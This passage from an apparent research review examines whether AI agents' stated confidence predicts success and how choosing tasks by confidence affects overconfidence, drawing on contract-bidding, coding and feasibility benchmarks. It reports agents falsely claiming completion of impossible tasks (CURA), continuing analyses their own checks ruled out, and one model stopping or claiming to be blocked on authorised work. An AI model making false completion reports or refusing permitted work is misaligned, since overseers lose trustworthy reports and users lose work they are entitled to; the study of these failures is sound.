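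### What the hard-easy effect implies for choosing tasks

The hard-easy effect does not by itself predict the selection effect, because it compares tasks with different success rates, and someone choosing a task knows only their confidence. Juslin and colleagues also plotted the gap between confidence and accuracy against mean confidence and found no reliable trend. The gap stayed near +0.09 for selected questions and near zero for random samples, whether mean confidence was high or low. A person who chose among whole sets of questions by confidence would therefore be about as overconfident on the chosen sets as on the rest.

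Someone who chose individual questions rather than whole sets, and answered only those they felt surest about, would look overconfident even if their average confidence over all the questions was accurate. In almost 40,000 answers from Juslin and colleagues' laboratory, people were right more than half the time when they said 50% and were sometimes wrong when they said 100%. Success therefore rose more slowly than confidence, with a slope below 1. The slope is closer to 1 for sets, possibly because averaging over a set cancels much of the random error in the individual ratings.

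In a 1994 paper, Erev, Wallsten and Budescu attributed patterns like this to random error and regression to the mean. On this view, the people in these experiments can become overconfident about the answers they choose even if they don't favor their own answers or flatter themselves.

Noise is a weaker explanation for the deceptive questions. Random error would scatter people's confidence in both directions, but participants' average confidence on these questions was 20 points too high. They had learned a rule that usually works, such as that a country's best-known city is its capital, and applied it where it fails. Each side of the dispute can explain part of this result. The error was systematic, but it raised the average so much because the experimenters had collected questions that provoke it.

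The remedy depends on the cause of the error. Shrinkage can correct random error, while asking people for reasons against their answer should help if they neglect evidence against it. The improvement that Koriat and colleagues found is consistent with either cause, since listing reasons also makes people think for longer, which could reduce random error.

Confidence is harder to correct when a test includes deceptive questions. In Koriat and Goldsmith's second experiment, confidence in volunteered answers needed a correction of 8 points on standard questions and 46 points on deceptive ones. A single correction for the whole test would be too large for the standard questions and too small for the deceptive ones, and the students behaved as if they could not tell the two kinds apart.

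## Experiments with agents that predict success and accept or decline

No published study of AI agents appears to report the overconfidence gap both for the tasks agents accepted and for all the tasks they were offered, as Koriat and Goldsmith's averages do for students. Barkan and colleagues came closest when they offered language models paid coding contracts, knowing in advance which contracts each model could complete. Other researchers have measured agents' confidence without letting them decline tasks, but their figures still put an upper limit on the selection effect and, in two cases, allow a rough estimate of it.

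Barkan and colleagues first measured how confident models were, in advance, of solving the 1,140 short Python tasks in BigCodeBench, a public benchmark. Each model, from the Llama, GPT or Claude family, read each task and estimated its percentage chance of solving it in one attempt. The researchers told the models not to solve the task yet and warned that failing after predicting success would be "a very costly mistake". Separately, each model attempted every task.

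Every model overestimated its success rate. Most gave higher confidence to tasks they could solve than to tasks they could not, but in the Llama and GPT families neither overconfidence nor this discrimination improved with general ability. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and seemed to discriminate better, although most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

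### Contracts that pay or cost a dollar

In the next experiment, each BigCodeBench task became a contract that paid $1 for a correct program and cost $1 for an incorrect one. Barkan and colleagues used only the 271 tasks that every model had solved and the 193 that every model had failed. A sequence of nine contracts can combine solvable and unsolvable tasks in 512 ways, and each model went through all 512, so exactly half of the contracts it was offered were solvable. A model would break even by accepting every contract or by accepting none. A model that predicted perfectly which tasks it would solve would accept half the contracts and earn an average of $0.50 per contract offered.

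For each contract offered, the model estimated its chance of success and accepted or declined. The conversation included earlier contracts and the results of those the model had accepted. It did not show whether the model would have succeeded at the contracts it declined, so a model that became too cautious would get no evidence of its mistake.

GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed at about zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective, accepting about half its offers by the fifth contract. Its profit rose, but its AUROC did not. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the ninth contract, with only slightly better discrimination. All the models still predicted a success rate above the true 50%.

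Barkan and colleagues do not report how often accepted contracts succeeded, but profit and acceptance rates imply it. If a model accepts a share a of its offers and completes a share s of those, it earns s − (1 − s) dollars per accepted contract. Its profit per offer is therefore p = a × (2s − 1), which gives

s = (1 + p/a) / 2

In an earlier post, *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025), the same researchers applied fixed thresholds to the models' estimates instead of letting the models decide. GPT-4.1 put its chance of success above the break-even point of 0.5 on every contract, so at that threshold it took them all and failed half. The most profitable threshold, 0.97, earned about $0.10 per offer. The success rates in the last column come from the formula.

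| Model and rule | Acceptance rate | Profit per offer | Derived success rate on accepted contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, own decisions | Not listed | About $0 | About 50% |
| GPT-4.1, threshold of 0.5 | 100% | $0 | 50% |
| GPT-4.1, threshold of 0.97 | Not listed | About $0.10 | 60% if it accepted half, 70% if a quarter |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, own decisions from the fifth contract | About 50% | Not listed | 50%, plus one point per cent of profit |
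| Perfect foresight | 50% | $0.50 | 100% |

The table has gaps where the researchers plotted results without listing the values. The row for the 0.97 threshold still shows how large the remaining overconfidence could be. If GPT-4.1 accepted half the offers at that threshold, it predicted at least a 97% chance of success on contracts that it completed 60% of the time.

### Why accepting less can pay

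An agent can earn more by declining more contracts, even if its discrimination stays the same. Suppose an agent is offered 100 contracts, 50 of them solvable, and gains $1 for each success and loses $1 for each failure. It gives 35 of the solvable contracts and 20 of the unsolvable ones a 0.95 chance of success, and all the others 0.80. Its AUROC is 0.65 regardless of which contracts it accepts. If it accepts everything above 0.5, it takes all 100 contracts and earns nothing. If it accepts only those above 0.9, it takes 55, completes 35 and earns $15.

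Barkan and colleagues explain most of the Claude Sonnet and GPT-4.5 gains in this way. Acceptance fell sharply in many large models, while stated confidence fell only a little. The abstract of an earlier version, *Do LLMs Know What They Are Capable Of?*, attributes the gains to increased risk aversion. The models' decisions closely followed a threshold, so a slightly more cautious model would decline many more contracts if most of its estimates lay just above that threshold.

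The agent in this example is less overconfident on the contracts it accepts than on all the contracts it is offered. Its confidence exceeds its success rate by 0.88 − 0.50 = 0.38 on all offers and by 0.95 − 0.64 = 0.31 on accepted ones, so the selection effect is −0.07. Its success rate is 30 points higher on accepted contracts than on declined ones, but its confidence is only 15 points higher, which gives a calibration slope of about 2.

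The same could be true of the real models. Because half of all offers were solvable, accepted contracts succeeded p/(2a) more often than the pool, so

selection effect = (mean confidence on accepted contracts − mean confidence on all offers) − p/(2a)

A model that is already very confident about all offers has little room to become more overconfident by choosing among them, because confidence cannot exceed 1. If its mean confidence over all offers is 0.80, its mean on accepted contracts can be at most 0.20 higher. If it also accepts half the offers and earns more than $0.20 per offer, its selection effect must be negative.

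Neither the paper nor its appendices give the mean confidence on accepted contracts, the one number missing for calculating the selection effect. Anyone with the raw results could calculate the effect for every model, because each offer has a stated confidence, a decision and a known outcome.

Choosing by confidence also helps only when the pool contains a mix of solvable and unsolvable contracts. In the post, the models did no better than chance when most contracts were solvable or when most were not, even with the best threshold. The agent in the example accepts 70% of solvable contracts and 40% of unsolvable ones. If those rates stay the same, it earns more by choosing than by accepting everything or declining everything only when between 36% and 67% of the contracts are solvable.

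The contract pool also differs from ordinary work because it leaves out the 676 tasks that some models solved and others failed, which are probably the hardest to judge in advance. The models worked without reasoning in these two experiments.

### When nearly all confidence is close to 100%

Kaddour and colleagues used a harder set of 100 tasks from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. The tasks required changing an average of 107 lines across about four files. They asked three models to estimate the chance that an agent running on the same model would succeed. For each model, one copy read the code and gave an estimate before the attempt. A second copy gave an estimate after reviewing the finished patch, and a third did so after being told to look for bugs in the patch.

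| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Mean confidence before the attempt | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Mean confidence after ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Mean confidence after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the attempt | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

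These agents could not decline a task, but the figures show what would happen if they accepted only tasks above a confidence threshold. For Gemini, a threshold of 50% would change almost nothing. If its confidence averages 99% over 100 tasks, it can be below 50% on at most two of them, even allowing for rounding. Gemini would therefore accept at least 98 tasks and complete between 20 and 22 of them. The gap between its confidence and its success rate would remain between 77 and 80 points, and the selection effect would be between zero and about three points. Because a selection effect near zero can mean that the agent declines almost nothing, a report of one should also give the coverage.

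Claude Opus 4.5's estimates varied more, and the published scores allow a rough calculation of its slope. The Brier score can be written as

Brier score = gap² + variance of outcomes + variance of confidence − 2 × covariance of confidence and outcomes

The slope of a straight line through the results is the covariance divided by the variance of confidence. Before the attempt, Opus had a gap of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.34 and an outcome variance of 0.27 × 0.73 = 0.197. The slope is therefore

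b = 0.5 + (0.37² + 0.197 − 0.34) / (2 × variance of confidence) = 0.5 − 0.003 / variance of confidence

If the standard deviation of Opus's confidence was 20 points, the slope was about 0.43. If its estimates were also normally distributed and it accepted only the half of the tasks it rated highest, its mean confidence would rise from 64% to 80%, but its success rate only from 27% to about 34%. The gap between the two would grow from 37 points to 46, a selection effect of +0.09.

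Rounding in the published figures could move this slope estimate by about 0.1 in either direction, and with only 100 tasks, its 95% interval would run from about 0 to 0.85. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the same calculation gives a slope of 0.75 if the standard deviation was 20 points and 1.5 if it was 10, so the sign of the model's selection effect is unknown.

Asking several models before accepting a task would not have helped much. Before the attempt, all three models made the same prediction, success or failure, on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those predictions were right.

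### Estimates during and after the work

Seeing the finished patch did not clearly help the models judge whether it worked. For all three models, estimates made before the attempt had a slightly higher AUROC than those made after ordinary review, but the 95% intervals are wide. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the interval was 0.50 to 0.75 before the attempt and 0.46 to 0.70 after review. For Claude Opus 4.5, it was 0.49 to 0.78 before and 0.42 to 0.67 after. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that reviewers become more confident when a patch looks plausible. In one case, the model estimated a 45% chance of success before the attempt because it might not know the exact name of a browser setting. After review the estimate rose to 82%, but the patch failed.

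Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence by 13 to 15 points. GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence fell by 11 points on patches that worked and 12 points on patches that failed, so the instruction did not help it tell them apart. For Gemini and Claude, confidence fell more on the failures, although the difference could be due to chance. The bug search cost $0.52 per patch, compared with $0.23 for ordinary review.

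Simple recalibration corrected average confidence better than the bug search did. Platt scaling uses past outcomes to fit an S-shaped curve that converts stated confidence into a more accurate probability. It reduced GPT-5.2-Codex's expected calibration error after ordinary review from 0.42 to 0.01, while the error with the bug search was 0.30. Even a perfectly calibrated model would usually have an error above 0.01 on 100 new tasks, so Kaddour and colleagues probably fitted and tested the curve on the same tasks.

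Platt scaling keeps the order of the estimates, so AUROC stays at 0.58. With such weak discrimination, nearly all the corrected probabilities would be close to the 35% average, and very few would exceed 50%. If a bad patch did as much harm as a good one did good, an agent using the corrected estimates would submit almost nothing. It would avoid the losses but also hold back most of the 35 patches that worked.

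An agent can also abandon a task partway through, which would make the finished tasks a selected group too. Barkan and colleagues tested ten models' confidence as they worked on 499 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls per repair, for example to read a file or run a test, and estimated its chance of success after every call. The researchers told the models in the prompt that accurate estimates mattered more than fixing the bug.

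All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on the repairs they would complete and slowly on those they would fail, so discrimination improved at first but later fell below its starting level. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Only four of the ten models discriminated significantly better after finishing than after the first call. Models that reasoned before acting did no better than the others.

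Kaddour and colleagues found the opposite trend. Claude Opus 4.5's mean estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through an attempt to 17% three quarters of the way through, but the drop was similar for attempts that succeeded and attempts that failed. A separate copy of the model made these estimates while reviewing the work, whereas Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work. That may explain the difference, though the tasks and models also differed.

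*Last Step Matters* (2026) also found that early confidence is a poor predictor of failure on long tasks. Mean confidence was 77% halfway through and 65% at the end, while the success rate was 31%. At both points, expected calibration error nearly equalled the gap between mean confidence and the success rate. This happens when confidence is too high in every bin, so the agents were overconfident even when they expressed doubt.

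### Training confidence on the final outcome

Training can improve the estimates themselves. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to predict at every step whether its whole attempt would succeed. The main experiment used ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-only world.

The model made six attempts at each training task. The final result of an attempt became the correct answer for every confidence it had stated along the way. At each step, the reward included

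1 − (c − Y)²

where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 if the attempt eventually succeeded and 0 if it failed. On average, this reward is highest when c equals the true chance of success. The model also earned rewards for completing the task and for stating its confidence in the right format. Hathidara tried four versions of the confidence reward, and trained a control model without one.

| Result on new ALFWorld tasks | Untrained | Control | Four trained versions |
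|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, all steps | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.05 to 0.12 |
| ECE, first three steps | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.05 to 0.13 |
| Success rate, most confident tenth of early steps | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.56 to 0.66 |
| Success rate, most confident half of tasks | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.35 to 0.36 |
| AUROC at the first step | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.64 to 0.70 |

Much of the improvement in ECE came from learning that most steps are part of failed attempts. The untrained agent completed 20% of its attempts, but failed attempts last longer, so only about 6% of all steps came from successful ones. Training cut mean confidence from 0.48 to between 0.08 and 0.16. A model that gave a confidence of 6% at every step would have an ECE near zero without using any information about the individual tasks.

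The success rate in the most confident tenth of early steps is better evidence, because a constant estimate could not raise it. The improvement in this rate was statistically reliable for three of the four versions. Training also improved results when the agent could act only on its more confident steps. Within the most confident tenth, however, higher confidence did not reliably mean more success, so Hathidara advises against trusting only the highest values.

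Training did not help the agent choose which half of the tasks to attempt. The untrained agent was already good at this. It completed 20% of its attempts overall and 36% in the half it rated higher, so it must have completed only about 4% in the other half. Limiting itself to the higher-rated half would make this agent more overconfident only if its mean confidence was more than 32 points higher there than in the other half, and Hathidara does not report that difference.

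Training might still improve task choice if the agent has to decide before doing any work. The test of the top half averaged confidence over the first three steps, when the agent had already seen the results of some actions. In a check that always used its most likely response, the untrained agent reported 50% confidence on every task at the first step. The trained versions could already partly predict which tasks they would complete.

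The agent learned mainly which tasks are hard. To test this, Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, so that difficulty could not explain any difference in confidence. In the first three steps, the untrained agent's AUROC was 0.61 and the trained versions scored between 0.59 and 0.66, with no reliable improvement. The comparison used only the 15 to 20 tasks on which an agent had both succeeded and failed. Knowing which tasks are hard is enough to choose among them, but an agent deciding whether to abandon an attempt also needs to know how that attempt is going.

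The result differed somewhat in TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, where the trained agent became better at telling good attempts from bad ones in the first few steps. Hathidara could not determine whether the improvement came from the confidence reward or from the agent stating its confidence more consistently.

A separate experiment with recorded episodes from WebShop, a simulated online store, provides enough detail to estimate a selection effect. Hathidara trained a version of the model with a reward only for ranking successes above failures, then grouped its estimates by confidence. Estimates of 0.8 or higher made up 39% of the total and averaged 0.86, with a success rate of 33%. Nearly all the others were between 0.2 and 0.8 and averaged 0.61, with a success rate of 20%.

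Over all the estimates, mean confidence was therefore about 0.70 and the success rate about 25%, a gap of +0.45. If an agent acted only on confidence of 0.8 or higher, the gap would be +0.53 and the selection effect about +0.08. The slope is about 0.5. The data come from one small model, the estimates are for steps within episodes rather than offers of whole tasks, and only 42% of responses included a confidence. But they show the predicted pattern in an agent, with selection raising both the success rate and overconfidence.

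A selector with access to the model's internals may not need to rely on stated confidence. Before training, the uncertainty in the model's word probabilities predicted success better than its stated confidence did in all three environments. In ALFWorld, the AUROC was 0.74 for word probabilities and 0.52 for stated confidence. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) predicted success from the internal activity of three small models working on command-line, database and Python tasks. These predictions were consistently better than those based on the models' output.

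### Models released since mid-2026

Nobody appears to have repeated the contract experiment with models released in the second half of 2026. In other tests, newer models have made forecasts about their own work, and not all of these models are overconfident.

Agents still overestimate their scores on long engineering projects. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, on 26 tasks such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database. The agents could test their work on some cases, but hidden cases determined the final score. On average, the agents scored 18 points lower on the hidden cases than on the visible ones, and they overestimated their hidden scores by 21 points. They seem to have expected to score about as well on the hidden cases as on the visible ones.

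The agents forecast a score rather than a probability of success, and they could not decline a project. Cole and colleagues also rejected tasks on which leading models already did well. Choosing tasks that models do badly on can make the models look more overconfident than they would be on ordinary work, as with the surprising quiz questions that Juslin and colleagues criticised.

Even estimates that are much too high can help an agent choose among its attempts. Each model in OWE-Bench made eight attempts at every task. For the seven strongest models, the attempt with the highest hidden score beat the average attempt by 14 to 18 points. Picking the attempt with the highest score on the visible cases achieved about half of that gain.

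In *rTaste* (2026), agents designed small research experiments and stated the probability that a particular event would occur in each. On average, Muse Spark 1.3 and three GPT models, including GPT-6 Astra, overestimated these probabilities, while Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 underestimated them. The agents made forecasts only for the designs they chose, not for those they rejected, so the results cannot show whether choosing affected accuracy.

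Newer agents also misjudge how long a task will take. In *AgentTime* (2026), three models predicted their own running time on 222 tasks. The prediction was too long for 83% of GPT-5.6 Sol's tasks, 66% of GPT-6 Astra's and 63% of Claude Fable 5.1's. Sol overestimated its time about threefold. An agent that chose jobs by expected profit per hour could decline long jobs that were worth taking, even if its estimates of success were accurate.

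An agent's forecasts may also reflect its knowledge of tasks in general more than its knowledge of itself. In *rTaste*, a language model that saw only the source paper and the registered plans forecast the results about as well as the agents that designed the experiments. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' predictions of their own behaviour with what they did on tests of capability, bias, flattery and cheating. The leading models were not detectably better than small models at predicting their own behaviour, and the leading models' predictions matched the small models' behaviour about as well as their own.

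Knowing how hard tasks are in general can still be enough for an agent to choose well among easy and hard ones. The contract experiment required only this knowledge, because Barkan and colleagues used only tasks that the original models had either all solved or all failed. They left out tasks that some models can do and others can't, for which an agent needs to know its own strengths.

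## Do agents act on the confidence they state?

The theory assumes that an agent accepts the tasks it rates highly and declines the others. In the contract experiment, the models' decisions followed their stated confidence. In several other tests, agents identified a reason a task would fail but carried on anyway.

### A utility function from contract decisions

Barkan and colleagues tested whether each model treated its stated probabilities as correct and chose as if maximising some utility that rises with profit. They grouped the contracts offered by the model's profit so far, which could range from −$8 to +$8. In each group, they found the confidence threshold that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. These thresholds matched nearly all of each model's decisions.

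A model should be indifferent between accepting and declining when its confidence equals its threshold. If t is the threshold at a profit of w dollars and u is utility, then

t × u(w + 1) + (1 − t) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

Barkan and colleagues set u(0) to 0 and u(1) to 1, then applied the equation repeatedly to find the other values. Suppose a model's threshold is 0.8 at every level of profit. At w = 0, the equation gives u(−1) = −4, so losing a dollar lowers utility four times as much as gaining one raises it. At w = 1, it gives u(2) = 1.25, so the second dollar adds a quarter as much utility as the first. If every dollar added the same utility, the threshold would be 0.5.

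A threshold above 0.5 therefore implies risk aversion. Barkan and colleagues found risk aversion in every model at every level of profit, though in most models it was weaker once losses passed $2. They call the decisions "approximately rational" because the models acted consistently with their stated probabilities. Those probabilities were too high, so the decisions could still lose money.

Only the thresholds put rationality to the test. Rearranging the equation gives

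u(w + 1) − u(w) = ((1 − t) / t) × (u(w) − u(w − 1))

so any threshold between 0 and 1 produces a utility that rises with profit. Even the threshold test is weak for a model that accepts nearly everything. If a model accepts 95% of its offers and picks the other 5% at random, a threshold of zero still reproduces 95% of its decisions.

The format may also have helped. Each model stated its chance of success and then its decision in the same reply, so it could make the decision fit the number. The instructions also told it to decline contracts it was not confident about. A high threshold could also reflect a correction for overconfidence rather than a dislike of risk. A model that has learned from its failures that it succeeds about 60% of the time when it states 90% might require a stated 90% before accepting, and its recovered utility function would look the same as a risk-averse model's.

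### Asking for the estimate and the decision separately

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, measured the confidence of four language models before giving them the option to decline. The models answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each. The researchers recorded the probability each model assigned to its chosen answer and, in a separate exchange, its stated confidence. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option for declining.

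Confidence from the first round predicted which questions a model would decline. Its effect was about ten times as large as that of other factors, such as the question's topic and wording. Stated confidence helped predict whether a model would decline in all four models, even though it was worse than answer probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Kumaran and colleagues also altered the internal activity of one model, Gemma 3, as it decided whether to answer. Adding a pattern associated with high confidence made it decline less often, and adding the opposite pattern made it decline more often. This is evidence that confidence causes the decision, but the pattern may also include something else, such as a general tendency to answer, because they derived it by comparing questions where the model strongly preferred an answer to declining with questions where it had little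 preference.

The researchers left a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, which declined only 4% of the questions, out of the analysis. The results therefore apply to models that decline fairly often when told it is "better to be safe than sorry".

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) also separates the confidence rating from the decision to commit to an answer or abstain. Confidence was more closely tied to this decision than to correctness. Such an agent would choose tasks by confidence, but its success rate would rise slowly with confidence. The theory predicts that it would become more overconfident on the tasks it accepts.

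### When the stakes rise and the decisions don't change

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a much weaker link between the confidence models state and whether they choose to answer. Models earned one point for a right answer, earned nothing for declining and lost λ points for a wrong answer. Under this scoring, answering is worthwhile when confidence is at least λ / (1 + λ), which is 0.50 for a penalty of 1, 0.91 for 10 and 0.99 for 100. The models answered almost every question at every penalty. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer changed very little.

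On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the ten models chose to answer or decline as their own confidence implied only 12% to 62% of the time when the penalty for a wrong answer was 10 or more. Wang and colleagues then made the choice for the models by applying the correct threshold to their stated confidence, which improved every model's score. GPT-5-nano's average, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.688 to −0.004. But all ten models still scored below zero, the score for declining every question. The improvement shows that the models answered too often, but it is weak evidence that their confidence could pick out the questions worth answering.

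These results conflict less than they seem to with those of Barkan and colleagues, who fitted a threshold to each model's decisions. Wang and colleagues instead required the threshold that the penalty implied. An agent can use its confidence consistently and still decline almost nothing. For example, a model that always answers when its confidence is above 0.2 would pass the first test at any penalty but fail the second at high penalties.

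### Impossible tasks and tasks beyond the agent

An impossible task often contains evidence of the obstacle, such as a missing file or conflicting instructions. A task that is possible but too hard for the agent may contain no such evidence, so the agent has to estimate what it can do.

Suppose that an agent is given 100 tasks, of which it can complete 50, 40 are possible but beyond it, and 10 are impossible. If it declines only the impossible tasks, its success rate on the tasks it attempts rises from 50% to 56%. If it also declined the 40 that are beyond it, the rate would be 100%. Tests that include impossible tasks measure whether an agent can recognise those tasks, and they usually count declining a possible task as a mistake even if the agent would have failed it.

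Chen and colleagues, at Salesforce, built such a test from command-line tasks and simulated retail customer service. They kept each original task as a feasible control and made altered versions that an agent should not complete as written. Some versions lacked something essential, some had conflicting or incomplete requirements, and some were traps, with an obstacle that appeared only after the agent started work. An agent that declined every task would do well on the altered versions but fail all the controls.

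The researchers scored each attempt at an altered task in four steps.

| Step | What the agent had to do |
|---|---|
| M0 | Identify the obstacle |
| M1 | Avoid making up a completed result |
| M2 | Formally abandon the task |
| M3 | Abandon it and give the correct reason |

The strict score required all four steps. It also required the agent to abandon the task itself, because the software around an agent can do so on its behalf. In one check on 64 tasks, that software filed all 53 valid abandonments.

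An agent running on GPT-5.5, before any attempt to improve it, identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 altered command-line tasks but met the strict standard in only 26. The other 28 were not all cases where the agent kept working despite the obstacle, because an agent could also lose credit by giving the wrong reason or by reporting the problem without formally abandoning the task.

An automated search then rewrote the agent's instructions and control software, leaving the model unchanged. When the search rewarded only correct declining, the strict score rose from 29 to 60 out of 64 on the command-line tasks used in the search. On new retail tasks, the version selected in the same way scored 8 out of 32, no better than before, and completed 9 of the 32 feasible tasks, down from 19. It never formally declined a feasible task, so mistaken refusals do not explain the drop. When the search also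 rewarded completing feasible tasks, the resulting agent scored 10 out of 32 on the altered tasks and completed 19 of the 32 feasible ones. These retail results come from one run per task.

The version of the agent rewarded only for declining completed half as many feasible tasks, even though its stated judgments of feasibility had improved. When asked separately for the probability that each new retail task was feasible, it separated feasible from altered tasks with an AUROC of 0.86, up from 0.63 before the search.

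### A separate step for declining

An agent may decline tasks more readily when a dedicated step decides whether to refuse them. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) tested a desktop computer agent on 361 tasks, 27 of them impossible. Before any work begins, a feasibility gate inspects files, windows and settings to decide whether the task can go ahead. The gate refused 20 of the 27 impossible tasks and none of the possible ones. A correct refusal cost less than a cent, while each impossible task the gate missed cost about 37 cents.

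All seven missed tasks ended with a false claim of completion. The part of the system that does the work could report failure but never did in about 9,100 calls, even though 71 tasks failed. The gate and this part run on the same model, so their different behavior probably comes from what each is asked to do, although Kumar and colleagues did not test the system without the gate. When the gate ran out of turns before reaching a verdict, as it did on 14 tasks, the software treated the task as feasible by default.

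Refusing impossible tasks can reduce overconfidence on the rest. The benchmark counts a correct refusal as a success, so 20 of the system's 290 successes were refusals. The other 270 came from the 341 tasks it attempted, a success rate of 79%. If it had also attempted the 20 refused tasks, the rate would have been 75%. Refusing them would widen the gap between the agent's mean confidence and its success rate only if its mean confidence were more than 79 percentage points lower on the refused tasks than on the others. The system does not state a probability of success, so the actual effect is unknown.

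### Continuing after a failed check

Agents also have to decide whether to continue a task they have started. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests this decision with 97 data-analysis tasks based on industrial quality control. In one kind of check, the agent must determine whether a measuring instrument is reliable before using its readings. If the instrument accounts for more than 30% of the variation in the measurements, the later analysis is invalid. Paired versions of a task present the same decision with different data, so that continuing is right in one version and wrong in the other.

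Across 13 models, agents made the right choice 92% of the time when they should have continued and 19% of the time when they should have stopped or taken another route. Often the agent had not calculated the check correctly. But in 272 decisions the agent had reported a correct result that ruled out the next step, and it acted on that result in only 71. In 174 of the other 201, the result appeared in the agent's record before the analysis it ruled out.

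The size of this difference depends on what counts as an error. The automatic scorer penalised an agent for running an invalid analysis even if its report left the result out. Experts instead judged a sample of the reports by what the agents concluded. On that sample, the difference between the two kinds of decision was 73 percentage points by the automatic score and 25 by the experts' judgment. The agents were better at leaving invalid results out of their conclusions than at stopping the analyses that produced them.

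Telling agents that a justified stop counts as finishing the task helped some of them. GPT-6-astra's accuracy rose from 23% to 79% when it should have stopped, but fell from 82% to 67% when it should have continued. The other 12 models stayed below 50% when they should have stopped. Peng and colleagues also tried stating the rules for each check explicitly. This raised DeepSeek-v4-pro's accuracy to 44% when it should have stopped, with almost no loss when it should have continued, but lowered GPT-6-astra's accuracy by 42 points when it should have continued.

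### Agents that find their own tasks

An agent that looks for work can only accept a task it has noticed. *AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz et al., 2026), a Microsoft study, gave agents access to simulated employees' email, chats, calendars and files. The agents had to list the tasks each employee still needed to do and then carry them out. The study tested 17 models three times each on the same 120 tasks.

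Over the 51 runs, the agents missed 907 tasks and wrongly listed 1,663. Of these false positives, 60% were requests that someone had already answered, 28% belonged to a colleague, and the rest came from background material that contained no request. Most misses happened on days when the agent found other tasks for the same employee, so it had usually overlooked or misread a single request.

Models that were good at finding tasks were not always good at doing them. Across the 17 models, the share of listed tasks that were genuine correlated only weakly (0.27) with performance on the tasks they carried out. GPT-6.1-sol missed only one or two tasks per run, but it stopped to ask a question or reported that it was blocked in 41% of the tasks it started, compared with 7% for Claude Opus 5.5. The agents already had authorisation for every change, so when GPT-6.1-sol stopped, it was closer to declining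 the task than to accepting it.

This setting makes the task pool harder to define. A request the agent never noticed belongs to the pool, since the agent could have taken it, but the agent neither stated a confidence for it nor decided to decline it. The agents also carried out only the genuine tasks on their lists, so the results do not show what would have happened if they had acted on the false positives. An agent in a real office might spend time on them or interfere with a colleague's work.

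### What a habit of accepting does to calibration

If an agent accepts tasks partly out of habit, its accepted tasks resemble the pool, and selection changes its calibration less. Suppose it accepts a random fraction h of all tasks whatever its confidence, and applies a threshold to the others. If a share s of the pool lies above the threshold, then

coverage = h + (1 − h) × s

selection effect = ((1 − h) × s / coverage) × selection effect with the threshold alone

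The tasks accepted out of habit are a random sample of the pool, so on average they have the same overconfidence gap as the pool. Only the tasks accepted because they passed the confidence threshold can make the gap across all accepted tasks differ from the pool's. The table applies this to the agent with spread-out confidence from the theory section. That agent rates half its tasks at 0.9 and completes 70% of them, and rates the other half at 0.3 and completes 50%.

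| Share accepted out of habit | Coverage | Success rate on accepted tasks | Selection effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 70% | +0.20 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 63% | +0.07 |
| 0.8 | 90% | 61% | +0.02 |
| 1 | 100% | 60% | 0 |

GPT-6-astra's results on the quality-control tasks show how much a habit of continuing can weaken an agent's choice of which tasks to continue. Suppose it should continue in half of its decisions and stop in the other half, and that every error means making the opposite choice. At its accuracy under the original instructions, 52% of its decisions to continue would be right, barely above the 50% it would get by always continuing. At its accuracy with permission to stop, the figure would be 76%.

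A selection effect near zero may only mean that the agent declines very few tasks, as with Gemini 3 Pro. An agent with a calibration slope above 1 misses a benefit by declining so few, because choosing tasks by confidence would have made it less overconfident.

An agent's habits may also depend on the kind of task, in which case the formula no longer holds. In the Microsoft study, agents stopped to ask a question or said they were blocked in 29% of the tasks they started in business systems such as finance and customer support, often because they mistook two separate requests for conflicting instructions. Leaving such tasks out can change the success rate at a given confidence, just as choosing tasks by pay can.

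A developer can override the habit by applying an external threshold to the agent's stated confidence, as Wang and colleagues did. For the agent in the table, this would restore both the higher success rate and the larger selection effect of the first row, so the developer would also need to recalibrate the agent's confidence.

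## Several agents competing for the same task

A system with several agents can offer each task to all of them and give it to the one that reports the highest confidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as a design pattern in which an agent's bid is its own estimate of how well it can do the task. The tasks an agent attempts therefore depend on the other agents' confidence as well as its own.

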